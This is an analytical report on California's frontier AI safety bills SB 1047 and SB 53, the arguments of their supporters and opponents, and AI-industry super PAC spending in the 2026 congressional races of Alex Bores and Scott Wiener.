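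In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that a federal standards agency had just published detailed draft guidance, and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never passing a law. As evidence of the danger, he cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. He also listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as election deepfakes and automated decisions. He explained that California usually deals with one problem per bill, and added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those bills too.

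That is a good answer on present harms but only a partial one on testing. Wiener often pointed out that the companies already ran safety tests, but that doesn't show the tests work. Lofgren and Eshoo pressed this point in an August 19 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, which could help against a biological attack but not against a cyberattack on the power grid.

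The amended bill's standard of reasonable care reduced the problem, since a court would ask what a careful developer could have done with the tests available at the time. Pelosi cited Li but left out equally eminent researchers who supported the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

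### Open-source models

Small companies can use advanced AI largely because bigger companies release their models openly. Lofgren argued that developers would stop doing this if they were liable for how other people used the models. She cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised against restricting open models for the time being. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

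Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but asked Wiener for changes to protect open-source developers. Li worried about students and academic researchers, who already had far less data and computing power than big technology companies. She thought a "kill switch" would set them back further, according to CalChamber (2024).

Wiener was right about the shutdown requirement. Since June, it had covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Lofgren was describing an older version of the bill. An entrepreneur who rented access to a company's model could still lose that access, but that could happen without any law. Wiener's answer on liability was weaker, because he had narrowed the original developer's responsibility for modified copies but not removed it.

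Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, told KQED that the bill mistakenly regulated the technology instead of harmful uses. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors at a town hall with Wiener, replied that the worst uses were already crimes. He said another law against them would not stop a terrorist, so the developer had to act earlier (reported in Transformer's *Wiener*).

Lofgren and Eshoo's August 19 letter raised a harder objection to answer, that a dangerous model published in another state would still reach California over the internet. The bill would have applied to any large developer that did business in California, wherever it published its models. But a foreign lab that did no business there could have ignored it, so the bill might have reduced the number of dangerous open models without keeping them all out.

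### Would companies leave?

The eight House members warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California", the Los Angeles Times reported. Incorporating elsewhere would have done little to avoid the bill, since it applied to anyone doing business in the state.

The threat that companies would withhold models from California was more realistic. Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release advanced models in Europe because of European rules. Wiener answered that no company would give up the world's fifth-largest economy. He was probably right that few companies would leave California, but too confident that they would keep releasing models there, since Meta was holding models back from Europe, a larger market.

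AI investment in California has boomed since SB 53 passed. That doesn't settle the argument about SB 1047, because SB 53 created no new liability.

### A job for Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, but they thought AI was different. They wrote that the federal interest was substantial and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also told Newsom that the bill would duplicate federal efforts.

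Wiener agreed that Congress should handle the problem but did not believe it would. He told Frazier and colleagues that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since the 1990s, and he blamed the industry's lobbying. Congress could override California's AI safety law at any time by passing its own. He also warned that federal AI safety work might go backwards if Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

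Trump won and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Lofgren had praised Newsom's veto partly because, she said, Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Two years later, Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law, so Wiener's prediction has been more accurate than hers.

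### What Wiener offered

Wiener's main concession to start-ups was the $100 million cost threshold, which he announced at the town hall with Kagan. Until then the bill had relied on computing power alone. He told the audience that he was "not looking to cover startups". Advocacy groups had urged him to require licenses for training large models, and he said he had refused because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train.

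Wiener later exempted companies that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, after complaints from start-up investors such as Garry Tan, head of the incubator Y Combinator. Wiener defended the bill at Y Combinator's headquarters in July 2024, but Tan said afterwards that he had not changed his mind, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

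The thresholds did not satisfy Lofgren and Eshoo either. They feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators to protect their own power. They wanted small firms to have a way to meet the same requirements. That request is somewhat at odds with their complaint that the bill would hurt small firms, but the worry about influence is reasonable.

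Wiener also argued that safety and innovation "complement each other". This is true when a disaster would turn the public against AI, but a company that delays a profitable release to run more tests gives up revenue. Wiener acknowledged this conflict when he told Frazier that trying to eliminate all risk could undermine innovation.

### Has California funded CalCompute?

Senator Scott Wiener's most concrete offer was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that was in SB 1047 from the start. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, from his office, said it would let start-ups, researchers and community groups help build large AI systems. It would have helped the academics Li was worried about, and Lofgren supported CalCompute.

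The CalCompute cluster was still only a plan in 2026. The relevant section of SB 53, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, sets up an unpaid consortium to report to the legislature on how to build the cluster and then disband. The section takes effect only once the legislature provides money.

There is no clear sign that CalCompute has received funding. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) shows that Newsom's January budget proposed four one-time items for the university, worth $32 million in total, and none was for CalCompute. The office also lists the seven largest one-time items in the July budget plan, at $9 million to $23 million each, and CalCompute is not among them. The legislature could have funded it through another agency or with a smaller sum. But a grant of under $9 million would buy little computing, given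 that SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million each in computing.

A large budget deficit was a good reason to wait in 2024, as Wiener knew from chairing the Senate's budget committee at the time. AI investment has since helped produce a surplus, so a lack of money is now a weaker explanation for the delay.

### How the companies divided

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic ended up cautiously favorable.

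Roughly 120 current and former employees of these companies disagreed with them and backed the bill, stating that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms. Axios reports that the signers included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly advanced AI, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Their statement is some evidence against Lofgren's claim that the science was not ready, since some of them knew the tests firsthand. But the signers were self-selected and a small part of a large workforce, so their statement doesn't show what most employees thought.

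SB 53 divided the industry less sharply. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, a few days before the final vote, though the company would have preferred a federal law. Anthropic already published a safety framework and wanted its competitors to be required to do the same. OpenAI was more worried about conflicting rules. It had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

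Some start-up founders also supported SB 53. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes several, including Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, which makes AI research tools. The law's main duties would not apply to companies of that size, so they had little to lose by supporting it, but their support weakened the claim that start-ups opposed regulation.

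### Did the two wings reconcile?

In the summer of 2024, Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" between AI safety experts and venture capitalists. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a bill of his that was based on a report Li had helped write, and Newsom went on to sign it. This support does not necessarily mean that Wiener had brought the two sides together.

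The contents of SB 53 suggest that Wiener reached agreement mostly by giving up the parts of SB 1047 that his opponents disliked. SB 53 consists largely of the parts that Lofgren and Eshoo had said they liked in August 2024, which were CalCompute, whistleblower protection and public reporting. Eshoo had already introduced a federal disclosure bill with Don Beyer by then.

The milder bill drew almost as many no votes in the State Senate as SB 1047 had. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, but the investors behind the super PAC Leading the Future were still not satisfied and kept spending against Bores.

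### Who changed position, and why

Pelosi, Khanna and Lofgren have given no clear public sign of changing their minds about SB 1047. Pelosi's endorsement in the 2026 race for her seat is weak evidence of her view on the bill, because choosing a candidate involves much more than one vetoed bill. Breed lost reelection in November 2024, and Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress two months later.

The table lists the clearest later moves by the bill's opponents.

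| Opponent of SB 1047 | Later move | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-led a report recommending disclosure and incident reporting; it endorsed no bill | June 2025 |
| Gavin Newsom | Signed SB 53 | September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits | May 2026 |
| Zoe Lofgren | Sat on a Democratic commission that rejected a federal draft blocking state laws | June 2026 |
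| OpenAI | Asked California for stricter rules on training and testing | After the Hugging Face attack |

The best explanation for what happened in 2025 is that the bills were weaker. Newsom's working group found that the evidence for weapons risks and loss of control had grown that spring, but if that evidence had been decisive, he should have wanted a stricter law than SB 1047.

OpenAI then accepted audits in Illinois, which SB 53 does not require, probably because it hoped that matching state laws would lead to a national standard. The weakening of the legislation doesn't explain the decision, and neither does the Hugging Face attack, which came two months later. OpenAI's later request to California, however, looks like a response to the attack.

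Many Democrats in Congress became more insistent in September 2026, but it is hard to tell how much they were responding to danger and how much to public opinion. The New Republic links their demands to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and to the company's announcement that it had stopped several attempts to develop biological weapons with its models. It also cites a 2026 survey in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. One survey can't show how far opinion has moved since 2024, and much of the public anger is about data centers.

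### The capture charge

Some critics think Wiener was too close to the industry, or at least to Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

Wiener had heard an earlier version of this charge, that large technology companies had drafted SB 1047. He told Frazier that it would be odd for Google and Meta to oppose a bill that let them capture their regulator. His reply answers the charge about large technology companies in general, but not the one about Anthropic, whose competitors would naturally oppose a law that suited it.

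There is evidence of Anthropic's influence. The company proposed many of the August 2024 amendments. SB 53 later included some of the requests that Wiener had refused in 2024, such as the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that spent money on Wiener and Bores.

SB 53's resemblance to Anthropic's requests doesn't prove that the company caused it, because opponents of regulation also wanted a narrower bill and Wiener needed Newsom's signature. The $40 million came after California and New York had passed their laws, though it could still influence later ones. SB 53 also places the same obligations on Anthropic as on OpenAI. In Illinois, Anthropic opposed a liability shield that would have protected both it and its rivals.

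In a September 2026 letter, Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and Didech asked all the leading companies to slow down together, and Wiener's office described it as a demand for immediate action. The letter is weak evidence of their independence, because they gave up little by sending it. Wiener's refusals in 2024 are stronger evidence, because he needed Anthropic's support and could not be sure of getting it.

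## What sponsorship cost Alex Bores: the 2026 primary in Manhattan

In October 2025, Alex Bores entered the race for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler had held since 1992 and was giving up. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026 would in effect decide who won the seat. Bores lost by 4,303 votes, after donors who objected to the RAISE Act spent about $8 million against him and donors who liked it spent more than twice as much to support him.

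### The two networks

Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Those gifts total $50 million, and Federal Election Commission records (FEC, 2026) show $50.1 million in contributions to the committee by the end of 2025. The network names several other backers, such as the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, but these four donors apparently supplied nearly all of its early money. Many reports call it OpenAI's super PAC, but the company has distanced itself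 from Brockman's gifts.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the network itself, which claimed that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April. Two of the affiliates split their spending by party, with Think Big covering Democratic races and American Mission Republican ones. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run ads on issues without naming its donors. The network is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that built up a huge fund in 2024, punished a few critics and rewarded friends in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

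Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded the rival network, Public First, a few months later. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. The nonprofit said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had given it $40 million by August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). On the day of the primary, Anthropic's gifts totaled $20 million.

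Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). This condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action had other donors, and it sent nearly $10 million to the super PAC backing Bores in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

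### From the first threat to the last ads

On November 16, 2025, Bores learned by phone that Leading the Future had made him its first target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million. Bores wrote in an essay for The Nation that Leading the Future's founders had said publicly they wanted to "make an example" of him. He told NOTUS, a political news site, that the donors' spending was a kind of venture capital investment, since light regulation could be worth trillions to them.

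The first ad, in December, criticized the RAISE Act, which Bores had not expected. He told Scola (2026), in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, that his opponents would avoid AI "because they're in the wrong" and would choose a more prominent subject. They soon did, with ads about his years at Palantir and the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This was an odd attack from a network that Lonsdale helped to fund, but in a Democratic primary a connection to deportations was probably more effective than any argument about safety plans. Bores answered that he had quit over that contract, though Bloomberg later questioned his account. He also repeatedly pointed out that the ads' funders were funding Donald Trump.

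The groups attacking Bores outspent his supporters at first. By early March they had spent $1.95 million, compared with $602,208 spent in support of him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By early June his supporters were ahead, $5.50 million to $4.17 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses FEC filings. Jobs and Democracy PAC was the largest spender among them, and two smaller super PACs, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had added about $2.5 million. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen also put in millions. The tracker also lists direct donations to Bores from AI company staff, including $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was paying for the ads against him.

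People who worry about AI catastrophe treated the race as an emergency. About a week before the vote, Shapira used *EMERGENCY EPISODE*, a special edition of his podcast on AI risk, to ask listeners for votes and donations. His guest, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, argued that a win for Bores would prove to other politicians that they could support AI safety without losing their careers.

His opponents Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, attacked him over this help, saying that he would be beholden to the cryptocurrency industry. Bores had raised about $3.7 million for his own campaign by June 3. Outside groups eventually spent $19 million on his behalf, roughly five times that amount.

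Think Big was also spending faster. A report it filed with the FEC (2026) on June 10 lists another $267,777 for digital, cable and streaming ads, and a running total for the year of $6,463,163. The final total was above $8 million, about half of it spent in the last three weeks.

Lasher won with 38.9 percent to 34.9 percent for Bores. Schlossberg took 10.9 percent, and five others shared most of the rest.

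### What the spending totals count

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the figure many people remember. Super PACs on both sides of the AI argument spent that total, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Sledge counts only the two main networks, which leaves out groups like You Can Push Back. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC count of the same two networks that is about $2 million higher than Sledge's. The highest figure, in Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*, includes spending by outside groups that had no interest in AI.

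| Total | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two networks, for and against Bores |
| About $23 million | CNBC, in UA.News | The same two: about $15 million for, $8.3 million against |
| More than $26 million | AdImpact, in Gizmodo | Advertising only, by primary day |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | All AI-related super PACs: $19 million for, $8 million against |
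| More than $40 million | Gizmodo and Gioino | All outside groups |

The first two totals differ because one counts $13 million in spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC and the other counts $15 million. Both counts use FEC records, and neither comes with an explanation of the difference. Most of the gap between $27 million and $40 million comes from the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher.

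After his defeat, Bores said the "oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race. They had pledged that much, but filings show they spent about $8.3 million. Spending in the primary came to $40 million, or about $370 for each of the 107,890 votes.

### Did the attack defeat him?

The simplest account is that Leading the Future set out to beat Bores, and he lost. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. Bores would have won if 2,152 people, or 2 percent of those who voted, had switched to him from Lasher. The $8 million in attack ads could plausibly have changed that many votes.

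Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued the opposite. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. He also found it telling that the network did not celebrate.

The polls don't settle this, but they do damage both stories. These are some of the published ones, in percent.

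| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, February 4–9 | 9 | 8 | 23 |
| GQR, February 25 – March 2 | 11 | 11 | 25 |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19 | 14 | 22 |
| Honan Strategy Group, April 16–22 | 19 | 28 | 20 |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21 | 20 | 17 |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20 | 22 | 11 |
| Result, June 23 | 34.9 | 38.9 | 10.9 |

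The timing is a problem for Calvin's argument. The single-digit poll is from February, when Leading the Future had been threatening Bores for more than two months and had already run ads, so if the attack made him a contender, it didn't do so quickly. His strong first day of fundraising, before anyone threatened him, also suggests that he already had donors who cared about AI.

Lasher's rise is a bigger problem for Calvin's backlash explanation. Between GQR's late-winter and May polls, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 12, though no AI super PAC was attacking Lasher. Schlossberg lost support over the same months, and many undecided voters seem to have settled on the two Assembly members. Bores might well have gained support this way without any backlash.

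The same numbers count against the claim that the attack caused his defeat. He gained ground while the ads were running, and the late surge in spending had no obvious effect. An Emerson poll in May had him 2 points behind with 32 percent undecided, and he lost by 4. A 2-point change is well within the margin of error for a poll of 425 people, so it is consistent with a small effect or none. Most of the other polls came from Democratic firms, and Public First Action released at least one, from late February, that had Bores narrowly ahead, so small differences between them mean little.

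My own reading would have to be that the attack did one thing fairly clearly, which was to bring in money for its target.

Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, reports that the campaign against Bores prompted the Anthropic-linked groups and Larsen to spend money supporting him. Without that campaign, safety donors would probably still have helped him, but they seem unlikely to have spent $19 million on an Assembly member.

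### Lasher's advantages

Lasher had plenty of support unrelated to AI. He had worked for both Nadler and Bloomberg, and The Nation's *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* notes that both men endorsed him, along with many of the district's Democratic clubs. Governor Hochul also endorsed him. Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting Lasher, more than Think Big spent on the race. To show that the $8 million of attacks decided the outcome, one would have to rule out Bloomberg's spending as the cause.

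Nadler's endorsement mattered most on the Upper West Side, his and Lasher's political base, where Lasher won comfortably. But establishment endorsements didn't guarantee victory that night, as voters in neighboring districts ousted two sitting congressmen and rejected a retiring member's chosen successor. Lasher also did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represents in the Assembly. The Palantir ads or Bloomberg's money might explain that.

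Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either man. Bores could not name a policy disagreement with Lasher when The New Yorker asked. The result is therefore very weak evidence of whether Manhattan Democrats want frontier AI laws. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future opposed Bores, who had wanted a stronger RAISE Act, but came to support the version Hochul signed. It never endorsed another candidate in the race. If it was trying to get a friendlier vote in Congress, the $8 million did not achieve that.

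### What one race cannot show

The spending may have been meant to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Bores had warned that a defeat would send a "chilling effect" through every statehouse.

There is little sign so far that the attack on Bores has deterred other legislators. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 two weeks after the primary, although the legislature had passed it in May. The day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over an AI transparency bill, won his primary for the State Senate. But bills that legislators were too nervous to write leave no record, so nobody can count them.

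It is also hard to draw conclusions from this race because nobody knows how Bores would have done with no outside spending on either side, or with spending only against him. Manhattan is richer and more Democratic than almost anywhere else, and few candidates can expect $19 million in outside support. AI may not have mattered much to voters either. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues nationally, even after a steep rise.

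For the same reasons, the RAISE Act alone does not explain the loss. Bores also lost because he ran for an open seat against a well-connected colleague. The bill clearly led to seven months of attacks on his character, but it also brought him most of his campaign money and nearly all of his national fame.

### After the primary

Bores was still in the Assembly that September, and his two-year term ends on December 31, 2026. New York holds its congressional and legislative primaries on the same day, so he probably gave up the chance to keep his seat by running for Congress.

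On September 15 he launched a nonprofit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. Gioino reports that it had raised $10 million and was seeking another $20 million in 2027. Bores wants to work through groups already active in 11 battleground states and get organizations that Democrats trust to agree on a minimum agenda for AI. He does not plan to outspend Leading the Future. He said seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and 16 members of Congress in the week after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. All of them were Democrats. These counts come from Bores himself, but they give no reason to think the party sees his campaign as a warning against sponsoring AI safety bills.

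Both networks became much less active after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 while holding $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

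Sledge suggests that the New York primary pushed the industry into a less public role. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen attributed this to the companies underestimating how much people hate data centers and AI systems they never asked for. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing a TechCrunch report, attributes a different explanation to Leading the Future, which is that the network preferred primaries all along because ads do more there for candidates voters don't know. Both the public mood and this strategy may have contributed.

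After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Public First's total at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Leading the Future had backed 48 candidates, 41 of whom won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that the crypto and AI super PACs won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. That included Leading the Future's largest expenditure of the general election, more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

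## What sponsorship cost and brought Scott Wiener: the 2026 race for Pelosi's seat

Four months after Bores lost in Manhattan, Scott Wiener won the race to succeed Nancy Pelosi, who has held her San Francisco House seat for nearly forty years. Leading the Future, the industry network that attacked Bores, does not appear to have run a similar campaign against Wiener. The main attack on his AI record came from a rival to his left, who said SB 53 was too weak.

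### An early start

Wiener had pledged to run only if Pelosi announced that she would not seek reelection. He entered the race in October 2025 anyway, reportedly expecting her to announce her plans within weeks, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. She announced her retirement the following month. Waiting would have put him at a disadvantage because Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy software engineer and former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, was already running and had been urging Pelosi to step aside.

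AI was a small part of Wiener's launch. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat*, he spent most of his video promising to resist President Trump, then turned to housing, insurance companies and his law against masked immigration agents. In Davis Vanguard's *Scott Wiener Discusses His Congressional Run with the Vanguard* (2025), he brought up AI regulation after health care and clean energy.

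Pelosi had long been friendly to technology companies. NOTUS's *The Race to Replace Nancy Pelosi Could Be All About Tech Regulation* reported that groups that wanted tougher rules for the industry hoped her successor would be more skeptical of it.

All three main candidates for Pelosi's seat wanted to regulate AI, according to Mission Local's comparison. Chakrabarti proposed a Federal AI Safety Administration that would test models and license companies to train them, which is stricter than anything in Wiener's bills or platform. Connie Chan, the San Francisco supervisor whom most unions backed, doubted that the technology was as powerful as people hoped or feared and thought it might be a bubble. She and Chakrabarti supported a moratorium on data centers, but Wiener did not.

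### Chakrabarti's charge

On April 20, 2026, Chakrabarti accused Wiener of working with the AI lobby to water down SB 53 and being rewarded with a "huge super PAC." New India Abroad quotes two examples he gave, that Wiener had "dramatically reduced" whistleblower protections and had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, a sum Chakrabarti claimed the companies spend every 20 minutes. That rate is about $26 billion a year, so the claim can only be true of the very largest companies.

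He was right about the fine and partly right about whistleblowers, since the final amendments excluded contractors and the law covers only employees who work on catastrophic risk. But his claim that this put AI out of line with every other industry goes too far. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 also lets some workers report a danger that breaks no law.

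Chakrabarti's claim about motive is much weaker. A legislative committee attributed the late changes to "opposition concerns" without naming anyone, and Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill. Chakrabarti treated "the AI lobby" as a single donor, but the money for Wiener came from Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter rules and would have little reason to reward him for weakening a bill. Still, Anthropic, a major funder of the group, endorsed SB 53 three days after the amendments Chakrabarti objected to. That timing is consistent with his suspicion, but Anthropic may also have already decided to back a bill it found acceptable.

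Public First Action's support for Wiener came to more than $3 million, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review after the election. The summary says his campaign "received" the money, but federal law does not allow contributions of that size to a candidate, so it must have been outside spending on his behalf.

Wiener answered in that interview that he had earned Public First's support by writing the country's first AI regulation and getting it enacted. Colorado enacted a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024, so his claim is true only of frontier safety laws. His answer explains well why a safety group would want him in Congress, but it doesn't explain why he accepted a $1 million fine in the law. The obvious reason is that he might otherwise have had no law at all, but saying so would have meant criticizing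 Newsom.

### Pelosi's endorsement and the November result

Pelosi endorsed Chan in May, shortly before the primary. She praised Chan's work on health care, education and labor, and her life as an immigrant. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, and Wiener had entered the race before she was ready to give up her seat, but she cited neither in her reported reasons for the endorsement.

California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party. The June primary eliminated Chakrabarti and left two Democrats, neither of whom wanted to license AI developers.

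Wiener's campaign made the most conspicuous use of AI in the race. In August it launched a chatbot parodying Chan at ConnieChan.ai and advertised it on billboards. Many people condemned the chatbot as racist and sexist. Pelosi and other Democratic women signed a letter calling it a "gross misuse of technology", and Wiener apologized and took it down. The mistake was especially awkward because he was campaigning for federal rules on AI-generated political content.

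Chan conceded the day after the election. With about 57 percent of the vote counted, the Associated Press had Wiener ahead by 55.5 percent to 44.5, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*. These figures were not certified, and Chan said she expected the margin "to narrow significantly". A month later, Axios described the race as tight.

### How much AI mattered

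Housing probably mattered more. Wiener campaigned on building more homes and portrayed Chan as an obstructionist, and his housing bills were the main reason the building trades worked against him. KALW's *Connie Chan concedes Congressional race to Scott Weiner* (2026) reports that people considered him the more moderate of the two. According to Waldron (2026), in *Maps*, he won by wide margins in parts of the city where many people vote. That pattern could reflect housing, ideology or who turns out, and it doesn't particularly support an explanation based on AI.

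Gaza did Wiener more visible damage than AI did. At a debate in January he declined to say whether Israel had committed genocide, then said days later that it had. He lost his leadership post in the legislature's Jewish caucus over the reversal, which did not win over his critics on the left. He said protesters forced him to leave the city's Trans March in June. Chan supported a full arms embargo on Israel, while Wiener would still have supplied it with defensive systems. J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, announced a $60,000 ad campaign for him in the primary, about a fiftieth of what Public First Action spent.

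Pelosi and most of organized labor backed Chan, while the California Democratic Party and the San Francisco Chronicle backed Wiener. In his victory statement, Wiener listed AI last among his goals, after the cost of living, ending wars and holding Trump accountable.

AI brought Wiener money and national attention, and there is little sign that it lost him votes. Chan doubted the risk of an AI catastrophe, which gave voters worried about one a reason to prefer Wiener, though voters angry about data centers had a reason to prefer her. Because both candidates favored regulation, his victory does not show that San Francisco endorsed SB 53.

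### What his platform adds to SB 53

*AI That Benefits Everyone*, Scott Wiener's campaign platform on AI, takes California's SB 53 as a starting point and says that "transparency is not enough". The table compares the platform's section on catastrophic risk with SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | Wiener's federal platform |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Existing state offices | A new federal body under civilian control |
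| Safety standards | Each company writes its own framework | Minimum standards for developers |
| Outside checks | None required | Independent third parties verify compliance |
| Disclosure | Frameworks and transparency reports | The same, plus complete "model specs", which describe how a model should behave |
| Redacted material | The company keeps the full text for five years | The regulator may read it |
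| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | "Steep", with no figure |
| Court orders | None provided for | Courts may stop development after repeated, willful violations |

Minimum standards would be the largest change. Under SB 53, a company complies by following its own framework, even if that framework is weak. According to Mission Local, the standards Wiener has in mind include testing models for dangerous capabilities. The platform does not specify who would write the standards or how strict they would be, and a bill would have to settle both.

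The demand for civilian control is partly a response to Trump. The platform accuses his administration of trying to bully AI companies into providing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Blumenthal and Hawley would instead give the testing to the Department of Energy. Its laboratories have more weapons expertise than a new agency would, so Wiener's regulator would probably need their help anyway.

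Under these rules, the hypothetical company in the test case could not redact its biological weapons result to hide it from the government. An independent body would check whether the model met the standards, but the platform doesn't specify whether the check must come before release. A court could stop the company only after repeated and willful violations, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation. The platform is therefore milder than Wiener's vetoed bill on a first dangerous release, but harsher on a persistent offender, because a court could halt development itself.

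Much of the rest concerns jobs and money, which Wiener had kept out of his safety bills. He proposes larger unemployment benefits and a tax on companies that make big profits from AI, including drug companies that use it to find new medicines. He also wants more federal money for safety research and wants data centers to pay for the power lines they need.

The same page is less accurate about his record. It says SB 1047 passed the legislature 32 to 1, but that was only the first Senate vote, and the final votes in both chambers were much closer. It also describes CalCompute as an existing computing cluster, though California has not built one yet.

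### From candidate to congressman-elect

In the MIT Technology Review interview, Wiener said he wanted a strong federal regulator and pointed to legislation by Ro Khanna, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. He also backed whistleblower protection, mandatory testing and audits, and a "kill switch". SB 1047 had required a full shutdown capability, but SB 53 dropped it. He opposed "broad" preemption of state laws, which leaves him room to accept a narrower version in a deal.

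He was responding partly to a new report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. MIT Technology Review said many people took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes meaningfully to its own progress. Wiener called the report "very concerning". According to Entrevue, he wanted to slow recursive self-improvement and saw the lack of cooperation with China as a major obstacle.

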